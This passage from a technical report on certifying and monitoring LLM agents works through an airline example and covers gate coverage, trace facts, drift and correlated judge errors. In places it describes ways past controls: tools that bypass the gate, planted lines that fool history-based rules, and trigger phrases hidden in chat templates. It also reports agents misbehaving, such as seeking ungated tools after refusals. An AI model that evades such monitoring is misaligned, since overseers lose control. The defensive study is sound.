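| Actions | The share of consequential actions that pass through the gate before they take effect | The agent can also cancel through a partner's booking system, which never calls the gate |
| Requirements | The share of certified requirements that have a runtime check | The policy forbids promising compensation, but no rule covers promises |
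| Facts | The share of the facts needed by those checks that the trace records | The trace leaves out the time of purchase |
| Violations | The share of violations that the gate detects, at a stated rate of false blocks | A classifier misses a customer who pretends to be a travel agent |

### How the gaps combine

Suppose the airline's gate covers 95% of actions, 80% of requirements and 70% of facts. If the gaps are independent, the gate is in a position to judge

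$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 \approx 0.53,$$

or 53% of violations. If it then detects 90% of those, it stops 48% of the total.

This multiplication works only if each figure is a share of violations, which people don't usually measure. Even if 95% of the agent's actions pass through the gate, most of the violations could be among the other 5%, since a tool that nobody connected to the gate may also be untested. The risk is greater if the agent looks for another tool after a refusal, because each refusal makes it more likely to try a tool without a gate.

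Even when the figures are shares of violations, the gaps may not be independent. A new service might bypass the gate, have no rules of its own and record very little, so that the same violations fall into all three gaps. The gate can judge 70% of violations if the two smaller gaps lie entirely inside the largest, but only 45% if the gaps do not overlap, because they then add up to 55%. Without assuming independence, the airline can say only that the gate can judge between 45% and 70% of violations.

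### Does every action reach the gate?

In computer security, a reference monitor is a mechanism that decides whether to allow each security-relevant operation. The system must always invoke it, the programs it constrains must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

Microsoft's demonstration bank failed to meet the first requirement. Its authorisation check for deposit accounts was correct, but services added later never called it. The check belonged to one service, so it protected a new service only if that service's developers knew about it and remembered to call it.

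Microsoft compared three versions of the bank's agent on the same 72 prompts, which its testing tool had generated from the general requirement. The original agent's violation rate was 8%. A more defensive prompt reduced it to 6%, and a single rule shared by all the services reduced it to 0%. None of the versions refused a legitimate request. These were synthetic cases run on the vendor's own demonstration agent, and Microsoft says they illustrate a way of working, not how common such failures are in production. The sample is also small, so 8% is at most about six prompts, and an agent with a true violation rate of 4% would get through 72 independent prompts without a violation about 5% of the time.

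The shared rule works across services because it tests a field that all their records have, the customer's risk tier. If the tier is "high net worth", "VIP" or "restricted", the rule withholds the record and directs the agent to a portal for verified reviews. However, the printed rule for reading records applies only to listed tools and treats a record with no risk tier as "standard". If a new service's tool is not listed or its records lack the field, the rule will let sensitive data through, and the bank will have its original problem again. The developers could reverse both defaults, so that the rule covers every tool not listed as harmless and treats a missing tier as sensitive. The bank would then get false blocks whenever it added a service. Nobody notices when a check fails to run, but staff would notice the false blocks and fix them.

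An action that bypasses the gate leaves no entry in the gate's log, so the airline needs a second record, like the booking database's list of changes, to detect such a gap. Any cancellation in the database without a matching verdict in the gate's log must have bypassed the gate.

Estimates of how much OpenAI monitors its own internal agents depend heavily on which traffic is counted. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring of internal coding agents, mainly in custom or local set-ups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later three-week examination of the system as it stood on 21 July 2026, carried out by an employee of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports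 METR's estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used OpenAI's stronger models through its general programming interface, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%. The Codex figure therefore describes only OpenAI's best-covered agents. Both estimates also count traffic that was eligible for monitoring, which may not all have been monitored, and monitoring an action does not mean that a gate could have blocked it.

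Rein and Kaufman also examined whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. The second requirement for a reference monitor is that they cannot. For the airline, this means the agent must have no permission to edit the gate's rules, restart the gate with different settings or write to its log.

Keeping a gate small enough to verify limits how much it can cover. A manager can check the cancellation rule in all eight combinations of its three facts, but nobody can check an LLM judge that way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists layers of monitoring that include probes of the model's internal activations, a reviewer model and an investigative agent. Such components can cover requirements that no short rule could express, but people can only test them, not verify them. The airline could use both kinds of check separately, with a short rule that must allow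 every cancellation before it goes through and a classifier that can add refusals but never overturn one.

### Requirements with no check at runtime

The demonstration bank had a second problem, which no shared rule could solve. Some customers pressed the agent to act on authority they claimed but could not prove. Their requests were otherwise well formed, so no field in the data separated them from legitimate ones. Microsoft tried a stricter prompt and a classifier on 120 new cases and observed no violations with either. But the agent with the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of the cases in which it should have helped. The agent with the classifier mishandled 27%, the same as the original agent, so the classifier added a runtime check without measurably worsening the already poor service to legitimate customers.

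A gate that looks at each call separately also can't check requirements on a sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Each of its steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour, so they had the same gap as the controls on single actions. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session. When it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Since OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures, the replay is weaker evidence about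 other kinds of failure.

Counting requirements can overstate or understate how much of the potential harm the runtime checks cover. If the airline has ten requirements and runtime checks for eight, its requirement coverage is 80%. But if the two without a check are "do not mislead customers" and "do not disclose other people's data", violations of those two may account for most of the harm the agent could do. The airline should therefore list the unchecked requirements by name, so that whoever approves the agent knows which ones depend on testing alone.

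### What the trace leaves out

Even a well-written rule is useless if the trace lacks the facts it refers to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured this by replaying recorded runs from public benchmarks through a monitor, without running any agent. They wrote five rules, each of which requires approval before one type of risky action: destroying something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rule for destructive actions is

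$$\mathbf{G}\ \forall a:\ \text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\ \text{approved}(a),$$

where **G** again means "at every moment" and **O** means "now or at some earlier moment".

Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker has planted instructions in the emails and other material an agent reads. These runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. STAC contains chains of harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains records of agents' behaviour that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

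| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The low detection rate on R-Judge comes from a gap in requirements, since none of the five rules covers harm that lies in the meaning of the text. Most of R-Judge's unsafe records involve this kind of harm, in the form of bad advice, misinformation or leaks of private information.

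The false alarms on AgentDojo have a different cause. None of its runs records an approval, so "approved earlier" is always false, and rules that should depend on the history become "flag every payment" or "flag every email". A list of suspicious words in tool names would give the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because attackers and customers both want to move money. The benchmarks also record the order of calls but not their times, so no monitor could apply the airline's 24-hour rule to these traces.

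Checking one more fact can make a rule considerably more precise. Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to flag a transfer only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account records. In the banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 44% of ordinary runs to 24%, though it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but in 700 ordinary banking runs with a range of models, the new rule cleared 75 that the old one had flagged.

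A rule that depends on the history can be fooled, because outsiders write part of that history. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line could make an attacker's account pass for a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. They tightened the rule to accept a recipient only if it came in the reply to a lookup that the agent itself had made. This stopped all the planted lines they tried, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms, but it would not help if an attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup. The two rules gave identical verdicts on runs without planted lines, so an airline that tested its gate only with honest customers could not tell which rule it was using.

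Kekatos and colleagues propose making rules about history testable by recording twelve fields for every event in a trace: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and trust domain. The existing benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient. The timestamp makes the airline's 24-hour rule checkable. An approval identifier can tie a customer's "yes" to one particular booking, which FORGE's airline rules did not do. The states before and after a call would show side effects, such as a cancelled return flight, and the trust domain distinguishes tool results from a customer's words.

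Adding fields doesn't help if nobody can fill them in. An AgentDojo user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve a payment the agent proposes later. In τ-bench, the policy requires confirmation, and customers speak about seven times per conversation. Of 1,980 recorded conversations, 52.5% contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But customers give this permission in their own words, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval. The airline would need either software that extracts confirmations from the conversation, which would make some errors, or a button for the customer to press.

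### Detection at a stated false-block rate

When violations are rare, even a moderate false-block rate means that most of the conversations a gate flags are false alarms. Suppose 1% of the airline's conversations contain a violation and the gate performs as the five rules did on AgentDojo. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag about 70 of the 100 with a violation and about 2,900 of the others, or about 41 false alarms for every real violation it catches. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review, not for blocking actions. Reviewing that many flagged conversations would still take a lot of staff.

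Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, report much better figures for agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation often contains rules such as "validate this file before using it". VIGIL has an LLM translate these rules into a formal policy. Before each call, a solver then checks whether the trace so far, together with the proposed call, would violate the policy. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three other methods on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation:

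| Method | Violations detected (of 72) | Legitimate runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which permits only listed calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

AgentSpec and Progent did poorly partly because they judge each call as the agent proposes it, while many of these violations depended on an earlier step or on which file the agent had used. On two other benchmarks, where a single call was usually enough to identify the violation, AgentSpec came within about two percentage points of VIGIL on a combined measure of misses and false alarms. Li and colleagues also looked for runs in which the documentation stated an enforceable rule, so the results don't show what share of an organisation's requirements could become rules.

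In a test that removed the details of commands, such as file names and options, VIGIL detected only 46 of the 72 violations and flagged 13 legitimate runs instead of 8. Multiplying the gaps in the airline's coverage would therefore not give their full effect, because a gate with fewer facts also makes more mistakes in the cases it still judges.

Li and colleagues then applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, using stand-ins for external programs so that no call had a real effect. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them (about 77%) as violations. In one, a Databricks skill required agents to stop if the command-line program was out of date, but the skills for deploying software didn't repeat the rule, and the agent went ahead after its version check had failed. Checking the alerts doesn't show how many violations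 VIGIL missed.

Some of the false alarms in the labelled runs came from errors in the LLM's translation of the rules. One rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the LLM left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

VIGIL missed these violations because the trace left out some of the agent's actions, a problem that better translation would not fix. One policy required an agent to run an integrity check after creating an archive and before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that created the archive and immediately deleted the file, but the trace recorded only that the script ran. VIGIL assumes that anything missing from the trace did not happen, so it missed the violation. The same assumption would have caused a false block if a script had performed the integrity check and the agent had then deleted the file itself.

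An airline whose agent can run scripts has the same problem. If one script made ten thousand forbidden cancellations, a test that compares the database before and after the run would find them, but a gate on the agent's tool calls would receive only the script's name and inputs. The airline could instead put the gate in front of the booking database, so that it checks every cancellation, whichever program requests it. The database holds the fare and the time of purchase but not what the customer agreed to, so the airline would have to send proof of her confirmation with each request.

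## What changes after certification, and when must an agent be certified again?

The airline's coverage figures and test results describe the agent, the gate and the customers at the time they were measured. Drift is any later change to the system or its setting that makes this evidence out of date. The term covers only cases where the certificate was right when the airline issued it. It therefore excludes assumptions that were false from the start, such as the assumption in Anthropic's exercises that the network was sealed, and services that the gate never covered.

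No single check notices every kind of drift:

| What changes | Example at the airline | What notices it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier updates the LLM but keeps its name | A comparison of model versions, or a repeat of the test suite |
| Instructions or tools | A developer adds a tool that issues refunds | A comparison of the running components with the certified ones |
| The policy | Free cancellation now lasts 48 hours instead of 24 | A record of which policy text each rule came from |
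| Customers and their requests | A storm brings thousands of requests to rebook whole families | A comparison of live conversations with the test suite |
| The judge or the gate | A new judge model passes more conversations | A repeat run on traces that people have already labelled |
| The facts of a case | A clerk approves a cancellation, and the customer then boards the flight | A check immediately before the action |

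The change in the first row has happened in practice. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* cites Chen and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a commercial LLM service's behaviour had changed substantially within months while its name stayed the same.

A policy change is easy to miss because the test suite and the gate can still give matching results. If nobody updates the rule they share, both will treat the cancellation of a 30-hour-old ticket as forbidden, and the airline will learn of the mistake when customers complain. The airline also has to decide which limit applies to a ticket bought the day before the change. If it is unclear which version of the policy applies, the controller that Bhadane and colleagues designed pauses the action.

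### Would a judge notice a swapped component?

The simplest way to detect a changed component is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code computed from the component's contents, and almost any edit changes it. The airline stores the hashes of the certified version in a list called a manifest, and later compares them with those of the running version.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* tested whether this comparison is necessary, or whether a good judge of the agent's output would detect the change anyway. The researchers fingerprinted six components: the model, its instructions, its tool descriptions, its document retrieval, the supporting software, and the code that edits the output. They altered one component at a time, mostly in ways that left the answers to the test tasks correct. The unaltered system and the six altered versions each attempted 120 tasks in nine runs, which gave 7,560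 scored answers. The table shows the share of answers that each evaluator accepted.

| Altered component | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B as judge | GPT-5-nano as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Model | 95.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Instructions | 95.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Tool descriptions | 92.7% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Document retrieval | 89.0% | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| Supporting software | 97.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
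| Output editing | 61.9% | 62.3% | 77.4% |
| Average of the six alterations | 88.6% | 89.3% | 94.1% |

The fingerprints exposed every alteration, as they were bound to, because the researchers altered only components on the manifest. Their main claim, that stronger judges detect fewer alterations, is also weaker than it sounds. GPT-5-nano accepted more answers from the unaltered system than the fixed rules did, and a judge assessing quality is right to accept a correct answer from an altered system. The better measure is the difference in acceptance rate between the unaltered system and the average altered one. It was 9.0 percentage points for the fixed rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano, so it did not shrink steadily as the judges improved.

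In a second test, GPT-5-nano judged directly whether each answer seemed to come from a system that had departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the answers from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from the system with altered instructions, so it did no better than guessing.

Some changes are impossible to detect from test answers. Let ε be the average difference between the two versions' answers on the test inputs, measured as total variation distance, which is 0 if the versions answer with identical probabilities and 1 if their answers never coincide. For any test that uses *N* answers, the probability of an alarm can differ between the two versions by at most

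$$N\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a hidden instruction takes effect only when a message contains a trigger phrase, and one message in 10,000 does. Then ε is at most 0.0001, and 100 random test messages can raise the probability of an alarm by at most one percentage point. If the phrase never occurs in the test inputs, ε is zero and running more tests doesn't raise that probability at all. The researchers built a system like this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It made the same decisions as the unaltered system on the ordinary tasks, but on 58 tasks containing the trigger, 81% of its answers were harmful.

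Fingerprints would have caught that change, but they cover only what is on the manifest. When the researchers hid the same instruction in the chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model, every fingerprint still matched, and 86% of the triggered answers were harmful. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, changed a third of the decisions but none of the fingerprints. A harmless rewording of the instructions caused a mismatch but changed no decisions. A mismatch should therefore lead to a review rather than an automatic shutdown.

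An airline that rents its LLM cannot fingerprint the model file because it does not hold it. It can instead ask the supplier for a fixed version and signed proof of what is running, or try to identify the model from its answers. In the study, answers to a set of 40 questions identified the correct model out of three 77% of the time. However, two models of very different sizes gave identical answers to 37.5% of the questions, and this method cannot detect changes to the other five components.

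### Approvals that no longer fit the case

The facts of a case can change within minutes while every component stays the same. In the insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues, the agent could approve a $4,800 payout under its $5,000 limit, but not the $7,200 that a later estimate required. Their controller stores every input behind the old approval, including the amount, the evidence, the approver's authority and the policy version, so that the approval can't be used to release the money.

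New facts enter an append-only log. If an event changes one of the stored inputs, the approval becomes stale and the controller reassesses the case. The controller would send the $7,200 claim to a senior reviewer. The old approval stays stale even if another estimate brings the loss back to $4,800, because the log still contains the change. The payment software checks the approval one last time, and no new event may enter the log between this check and the instruction to pay.

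Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without. They compared their controller with one that judged each action only once. In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval. Their controller identified all 15, stopped 14 of the actions, and compensated for the one that had already taken effect. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead given the final facts, 15 took effect under the comparison controller and one under theirs. But their controller required people to review 14 of the 43 proposed actions, compared with five under the other.

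Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge how little this proves. They wrote the cases and rules themselves, no live agent took part, and the comparison controller could not, by design, re-evaluate anything. They also acknowledge that a gate that applied the current policy just before each action could detect many of the same changes. Such a gate would stop the $7,200 payout by comparing the amount with the limit. Their design also records which approval the agent relied on and why it lapsed, which matters most in a later dispute. Their controller can react only to logged events, so an estimate left unread in someone's inbox will not stop the payment.

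A gate that reacts to every change causes a different problem. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied agents that manage computer infrastructure. One of their examples is an agent about to release a data snapshot that has passed validation. While the agent is planning, another program may update an audit field in the snapshot's record, which is harmless, or mark the validation as failed, which makes the release unsafe. Both change the record's version number. Zheng and colleagues ran 16 operations like this on a real database and compared three guards:

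| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | All attempts that ended safely and successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the guards allowed an unsafe write under the conditions declared in advance, whereas 45.5% of writes without a guard were unsafe. The 80% partly reflects the test's design, since it depends on how many of the harmless changes touched the record in question, so an airline's figure could be quite different.

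The third guard checks only the conditions that somebody wrote down. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards outside those conditions, and all five got past it. The second guard failed when it took the version number from the model's proposal instead of from the software that had read the record. Small models often copied the number wrongly, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions then led to an unsafe write, and for Phi-4-mini the figure was 14.7%.

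Suppose an airline clerk approves a cancellation and somebody then adds a meal preference to the booking. A guard that checks whether the booking record has changed would block the cancellation unnecessarily. It would also wrongly allow a cancellation if the booking was 23 hours and 55 minutes old at approval but more than 24 hours old at cancellation, because time passes without changing the record. Rechecking the cancellation rule would allow the first cancellation and block the second.

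If an approval rested on a person's judgement, a change to anything that person relied on should send the case back to them, even if the rules are still met. A clerk who waives the fare rules for a bereaved customer, for example, weighs factors that no formula includes, so rechecking a rule can't replace her decision. The controller built by Bhadane and colleagues works roughly this way. In one of their 15 clean cases, the amount changed but stayed within the same limit, and the controller still required a new decision. It ignores changes to anything not on its list of inputs. When the researchers added 10 to 20 irrelevant events to each of five cases, it cancelled no approvals, while a version that reacted to any change cancelled all five. But if the list omits an input that mattered, the approval will remain in force even after that input changes.

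### Changing the gate safely

Gates also change, and a bad update can let violations through or block customers who did nothing wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's procedure for updating its gates. These gates check customers' messages and agents' replies instead of individual tool calls, but an airline could use the same procedure for its cancellation gate.

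Each of Uber's agents has its own lists of allowed and blocked requests, which a language model applies. To change the lists, a developer edits a copy rather than the version in use, and tests it on three sets of examples. One is a frozen regression set of clear cases that every version must get right. The others contain attacks and a sample of real traffic. The examples that prompted the change do not count towards the result, since an update could fix those few and nothing else.

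One of Uber's experiments shows why several measures are needed. Pal and colleagues added a list of blocked requests to a gate that already had a list of allowed ones. On a benchmark, the share of forbidden messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. A test that measured only missed violations would have approved this update despite the rise in blocked legitimate messages.

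If the new version passes, and an independent reviewer agrees, it runs in shadow mode. It checks a sample of live traffic alongside the current gate, but its results have no effect. Next, it gates a limited part of the traffic, and finally all of it. If anything goes wrong, Uber restores the previous version, which it has kept unchanged.

Suppose the airline's new gate disagrees with the old one on 200 of 10,000 calls. This 2% disagreement rate alone doesn't show which gate is better. Staff review the 200 calls and find that the new gate was right on 140 and the old one on 60. Since every verdict is either "allow" or "block", exactly one gate was wrong each time, so the new gate made 80 fewer errors. Each gate's total number of errors is still unknown, because both may have been wrong on some of the other 9,800 calls. Pal and colleagues therefore also have people review a sample of cases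 where the automatic verdicts agree.

Neither shadow mode nor a replay of recorded calls can show how the agent would respond to the new gate's refusals, so this can only be observed in the limited release.

### How many labels does it take to notice a rise in violations?

Drift in the customers or in an unlisted component may show up only as more violations. Suppose the tests found violations in 1% of the agent's cancellations, and the airline wants to know whether the rate has risen to 2%. It could use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Staff label a random sample of cancellations one at a time and update a score that starts at zero. A violation changes the score by

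$$\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} \approx +0.693,$$

and a correct cancellation changes it by

$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx -0.0102.$$

If the airline accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the rise, the limits are $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx \pm 2.94$. The airline concludes that the rate is 2% at the upper limit and still 1% at the lower limit, and it keeps labelling in between. Five violations in the first 50 cancellations would trigger an alarm. About 290 correct cancellations in a row would let the airline conclude that the rate is still 1%.

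If the true rate is 2%, each label raises the score on average by

$$0.02 \times 0.693 - 0.98 \times 0.0102 \approx 0.0039.$$

The score finishes at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so its average final value is $0.9 \times 2.94 \approx 2.65$. The average number of labels is therefore

$$\frac{2.65}{0.0039} \approx 680.$$

The real average is somewhat higher, because the last violation usually pushes the score past the limit. If the rate is still 1%, the test takes about 850 labels. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need about 1,550 for the same error rates. An airline that starts a new test whenever the last one ends in an all-clear can expect a false alarm about once every 17,000 labels.

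A large airline might process 680 cancellations in a couple of hours, but labelling them would take much longer. The gate can't supply the labels, because it would have blocked any violation it could detect. The remaining violations depend on things like whether the customer really agreed, and a person has to read the conversation to find out. At five minutes each, 680 labels take about 57 hours of work. If staff label 100 cancellations a day while the agent makes 10,000 a day, the alarm comes after about a week, by which time customers have suffered nearly 700 more violations than at the old rate.

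Labels from an LLM judge would cost less but be less informative. Suppose the judge catches half of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of correct cancellations. When the true violation rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of cancellations it flags rises only from 5.45% to 5.9%, and the same test needs about 14,000 labels. The airline could afford that many automatic labels, but the result would depend on the judge staying the same. If an update raised the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the flagged share would rise from 5.45% to 6.4% even though the agent had not changed, and the airline would investigate the wrong component. The airline therefore has to keep testing the judge on traces that people have labelled.

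Uber combines the two. A stronger model labels examples from live traffic without access to the gate's verdict. People then settle the cases where the model and the gate disagree, and check some of those where they agree. Pal and colleagues report that their gates block fewer than 1% of legitimate messages in production and allow fewer than 2% of forbidden ones.

### What the law counts as a new system

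The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An airline's customer-service agent is probably not one of them, but the Act's rules offer a detailed model for deciding when a system needs a new approval. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before release and another after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a second assessment by planning an update in advance and having it assessed at the start.

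The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. This could discourage providers from redesigning old systems to make them safer, because doing so may require a full assessment.

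The Act does not state whether replacing an agent's LLM is a substantial modification. The European Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments. The answer matters to buyers as well as sellers, because a company that substantially modifies somebody else's system can become its legal provider, according to the law firm Steptoe in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The original provider must then share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had expressly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one.

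A change in the customers is not a change to the system, so it can't be a substantial modification, however much it affects the results. The Act deals with such changes through monitoring after release. Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Whatever the template contains, providers will need labelled cases to detect a rise in violations.

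US regulators have taken the idea of approving changes in advance further for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the agency's August 2025 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. For example, a maker of software that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new machines, provided that the retrained version finds at least as many fractures in a fixed set of test images as the previous one did.

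The plan doesn't cover every change. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance includes a flowchart and explains when a modification still requires a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding.

An airline could adopt such a plan voluntarily. Whoever approves the agent would agree in advance which changes the engineers may make on their own, and which results they must obtain first:

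| Change | What must happen before full release |
|---|---|
| New wording for the agent's greeting | The agent passes the frozen regression cases |
| New version of the LLM | The agent and gate together pass the full test suite, then a limited release |
| Free cancellation extended to 48 hours | Staff correct the rule and the answer keys, add cases close to the new limit, and rerun the suite |
| Stricter gate | The gate passes shadow mode, then the agent and gate together pass the full test suite and a limited release |
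| New tool that issues refunds | The approvers certify the agent again |

The refund tool needs a new decision from the approvers because they never considered whether the agent should be allowed to pay out money, and test results alone cannot settle that. The approvers must also decide again if an update that the plan permits fails its tests and the engineers still want to release it.

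## When should the two checks be kept independent?

An airline that reruns the same test suite after every update will miss the same violations every time. Suppose its agent has 50 faults, each causing a different violation, and the check that scores the tests detects 80% of the violations. The engineers repair the 40 faults that caused them. If the airline then uses the same check as its gate, and the check always gives the same verdict on the same action, the gate will miss the 10 remaining violations, just as the tests did. A different check that also detects 80% of violations, but whose misses are unrelated to the first check's, would stop 8 of the 10.

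Engineers speak of a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several protections at once. With two identical checks, every miss is a common-mode failure. With two different checks, the number depends on how far their misses overlap. If each check misses 20% of violations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the expected number of the 50 violations that get past both is

$$50 \times (0.2^2 + \rho \times 0.2 \times 0.8) = 2 + 8\rho.$$

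This gives 2 for independent checks and 10 for identical ones. Real pairs of checks usually fall between the two, even when no part of one check was copied from the other.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

In the 1980s, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same critical program and using the majority's output. The proposal relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more.

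Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Ambiguous wording probably didn't cause these mistakes, since an earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's ambiguities. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

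Knight and Leveson caution that their experiment used only one small problem and that the result may not extend to others. They also don't conclude that a second program is useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later found that several versions can make a system usefully more reliable even if their failures are not independent.

One explanation is that some cases are harder than others for everybody. Suppose a fifth of the airline's violations are hard to recognise, perhaps because they depend on what the customer meant. Each check misses 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the rest, which is 20% overall. Even if the two checks have nothing else in common, the share that both miss is

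$$0.2 \times 0.6^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.08,$$

or 4 of the 50 violations instead of 2. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. If θ stands for a check's chance of failing on a particular case, the chance that checks *A* and *B* both fail on a random case is

$$p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

In the airline's example, the covariance is 0.04, as large as the product itself.

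### How far do language models' errors overlap?

If an airline uses one LLM judge to score its tests and another as its gate, buying them from different companies does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. At 0.21, about 3.7 of the airline's 50 violations would get past both checks, so the second judge would stop about 6 of the 10 the first missed. Judges that gate an agent's actions may overlap more or less than the ones in this study.

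The overlap can be much worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote. Switching to a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper, specialised decision models and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

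When two judges share an error, they give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to expose some of these errors without an answer key. Researchers pair each claim with its logical opposite, so exactly one is true, and ask the models about both. The airline could ask each judge whether the policy allowed a certain cancellation, and separately whether the policy forbade it. If both judges say yes to both questions, they share an error. The method can't detect a shared error when each judge's two answers are consistent with each other.

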